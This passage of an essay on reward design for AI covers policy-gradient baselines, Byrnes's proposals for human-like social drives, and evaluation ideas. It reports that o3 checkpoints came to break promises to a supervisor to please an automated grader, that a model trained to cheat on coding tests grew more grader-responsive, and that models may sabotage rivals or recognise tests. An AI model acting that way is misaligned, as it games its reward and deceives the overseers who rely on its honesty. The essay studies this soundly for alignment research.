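Here *R* is the answer's reward and *b*, the baseline, is the amount subtracted. π(*y*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and ∇log π(*y*) is the direction to change the model's settings to make that answer more likely.

On average, the baseline has no effect on the direction of learning. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a short proof. If we add up the baseline's part over all possible answers, weighting each by its probability, we get

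*b* × Σ π(*y*) ∇log π(*y*) = *b* × Σ ∇π(*y*) = *b* × ∇1 = 0.

The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the settings. If one answer scores 6 and another scores 4, subtracting 5 leaves 1 and −1, so the first is still better by 2. The subtraction only makes learning less erratic. Without it, the model would become more likely to repeat the worse answer each time it tried it.

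The proof requires that the answer can't affect its own baseline. Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the baseline may still depend on other answers to the same prompt, as long as the model produces them independently. In the leave-one-out method, the baseline is the average score of those other answers. If three answers score 6, 4 and 8, subtracting each answer's baseline gives 0, −3 and 3, the same as the relative rewards of the three report writers.

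The incentives are different, though, because no answer can lower another's score. The best policy is still to give the best answer. The report writer gained by changing the number that the designer subtracted from its approval, which a model that answers each prompt separately can't do. If developers used the leave-one-out method on agents that shared a workspace, the agents could lower one another's scores, and training could reinforce sabotage.

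Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, subtracts the average score of the whole group, including the answer being scored, which turns scores of 6, 4 and 8 into 0, −2 and 2. Han and Hu show that including the answer only multiplies every change by the same factor, here two-thirds. GRPO normally also divides by the group's standard deviation, as *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains, so the same difference in scores counts for more in a group with similar scores.

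*CoRPO* (2025) points out that when answers receive grades rather than just a pass or fail, a wrong answer can still score above its group's average and so become more likely. This may slow the model's progress towards correct answers, but it gives the model no incentive to make other answers worse.

### Comparison without competitors

A designer might want some kind of comparison because it can help an agent learn. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated agents that searched a small grid for food, which was worth 1 point for each step they spent on it. Some agents learned from these points alone. Others learned from the points minus an "aspiration level" of 0.9. Over 2,500 steps, the agents with an aspiration level collected an average of 2,097 points, and the others collected 1,322. When the food moved every 1,250 steps, the agents with an aspiration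 level averaged 2,669 points over 5,000 steps, and the others averaged 840.

The aspiration level helped because each visit to an empty square counted as a loss of 0.9, so the agents came to prefer squares they hadn't tried, which they still valued at 0. The other agents had no reason to prefer new squares to old ones. When the aspiration level was too high, the agents rated every square badly and did worse. The agents without an aspiration level also had no bonus for exploring, which designers can add directly, so comparison may not be the only way to get this benefit.

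Dubey and colleagues suggest that people may learn their aspirations from their peers, but the researchers set the agents' aspiration level themselves. The agents thus benefited from comparing rewards with a fixed number. In the changing grid, they did best (2,846 points) when they also compared each reward with what they had come to expect. Neither comparison depended on how other agents did, so a machine can be hard to satisfy without competing with anyone.

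### Which social drives to copy

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes proposes giving a brain-like AGI versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and leaving out the rewards for seeing enemies suffer and for provoking them. Programmers could do this by fixing the machine's friend-or-enemy setting so that everyone counts as a friend. He thinks such a machine could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. It might still discredit a human rival to win scarce praise, but the rival's distress would count against doing so.

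Byrnes worries that a machine without spite might not recognise it in people, because in his theory we read others' feelings through circuits trained on our own feelings. It might mistake a cruel joke for a friendly one. Programmers might have to include a small amount of spite, perhaps only during training. Or they could let the machine watch many videos of people, then find and label the concepts of human emotions that had formed inside it.

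He also wants the machine to take pride in being honest, and describes two ways people come to take pride in something. Suppose Bob becomes proud of his knowledge of wine. On the "person-first" path, people Bob admires think knowing about wine is impressive. On the "desire-first" path, Bob loves wine first. Other wine lovers then excite him, he comes to admire them, and he enjoys imagining what they would think of him.

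The person-first path seems convenient for a designer, because she can choose whose approval counts. Parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire, but a designer could use software that recognises people on video to limit the reward to those she trusts. She has much less control over how the machine wins their approval. Even if she chooses someone scrupulous, he will approve of some answers that are honest and others that only sound honest. The machine may therefore learn to seek his approval by any means, which is why Byrnes fears that this path leads to a "conventional status drive".

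Byrnes considers a way to make the person-first path work. If the machine learned to please Hugh honestly before it learned to do so dishonestly, programmers could stop updating its motives in between. He doubts it would learn in that order, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how an answer comes across.

Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first path. A machine with a built-in dislike of confusion might come to admire people who explain things truthfully, and take pride in doing the same. He thinks this is how he became so scrupulous about honesty. One attraction of this path is that one agent can gain understanding without leaving others with less. But Byrnes admits that he is hazy about some of the details, and his own life is weak evidence that the method would work in a machine. People who love finding things out, such as inventors, also sometimes keep their discoveries secret.

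### Would norms survive extreme power?

Byrnes debates this in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. He can picture it because it might happen. A superintelligent machine could devise lies that nobody would ever detect, so the thought of being caught would not deter it.

The optimist replies that imagined audiences matter to people too, and nobody can gain a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it. The pessimist thinks that imagined audiences work only if real people sometimes back them up, because people with no social contact, or with unchecked power, tend to start thinking and behaving badly. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The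 optimist adds that even if humans do need real people to prevent this decline, programmers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it.

The optimist's best argument draws on Byrnes's own experience of shame. He dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing in public if he is confident that he is right. He seems to fear failing his own standard more than losing anyone's approval. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can persist despite great differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way.

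His introspection suggests that he has standards of his own, but he has never had the power to escape everyone else's. Lee is a single example, and the optimist concedes that even he did not have absolute power. The Ju/'hoansi hunters fit the pessimist's view better, since they stay modest in groups that could expel them.

The dialogue also covers a slower failure, in which a machine that wanted people to feel as much pleasure as possible might obey every norm while gradually changing the norms to suit that goal. The optimist thinks a machine with foresight would notice the drift and, if it valued the norms, resist it. Byrnes thinks the outcome depends on the balance between the two motives, and he doesn't know where to set it.

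### Learning to please the grader

Language models provide some evidence about Byrnes's fear that a machine will learn to please its judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In such a run, an automated grader scores the model's work. The grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model that aims to please the grader usually behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want.

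To separate the two aims, Højmark and colleagues made copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another learned the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep its promise or use the tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

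| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided with the grader more when it disagreed with users or with OpenAI's leadership. When users disagreed with leadership, the effect of the documents changed much less over the run.

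They also tested a different model that another organisation's training had taught to cheat on coding tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. So learning to cheat for reward seems to have made it more responsive to the grader in general.

The models had no rivals in these tests, so the results are not evidence of a desire for rank. The grader is also a program, so its score only stands in for approval. But the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded, which is much like what Byrnes fears from the person-first path. The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run, and other training methods might produce a different result.

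### Tests for a hidden desire for status

Reading the code can't rule out a desire for status that develops during training. Before trusting that there is none, a designer should run at least these tests:

- Let the machine choose privately between 6 units of approval for itself and 8 for another agent, or 5 for itself and 2 for the other. If it wants only approval, it should take the 6. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tested language models for this kind of preference and found that some maximised their own payoff while others preferred an advantage over their competitors.
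- Give it a cheap, secret way to discredit another agent, first when this can't affect its own approval and then when praise is scarce. Sabotage only in the second case suggests that it wants approval, while sabotage in both suggests that it wants to be ahead.
- Tell it that it has fallen from second to fifth place but that people approve of it as much as before. See whether it gives anything up to regain its place or to hide the result.
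- Let it influence the judges without improving its work, for instance by choosing which of its results they see.
- Change its beliefs about what the judges reward, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether its honesty changes too.
- Convince it that nobody will ever check its work, keep training it under those conditions, and see how long it goes on following norms.

She should also train another machine with a relative reward and run the same tests on it. If the tests don't detect a desire for status in that machine, their failure to detect one in the first machine means little. Højmark and colleagues checked their method in a similar way, on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but in three of four sets of tasks it suggested that the model trained to please users slightly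 favoured the grader.

The designer would need to repeat the tests throughout training, since the early version of o3 behaved in ways that did little to predict the behaviour of the late one. Even then, the machine might recognise a test. One model in the study by Højmark and colleagues reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The designer also can't safely test how the machine would treat people who had lost all power over it, except in simulations, which it might recognise too.
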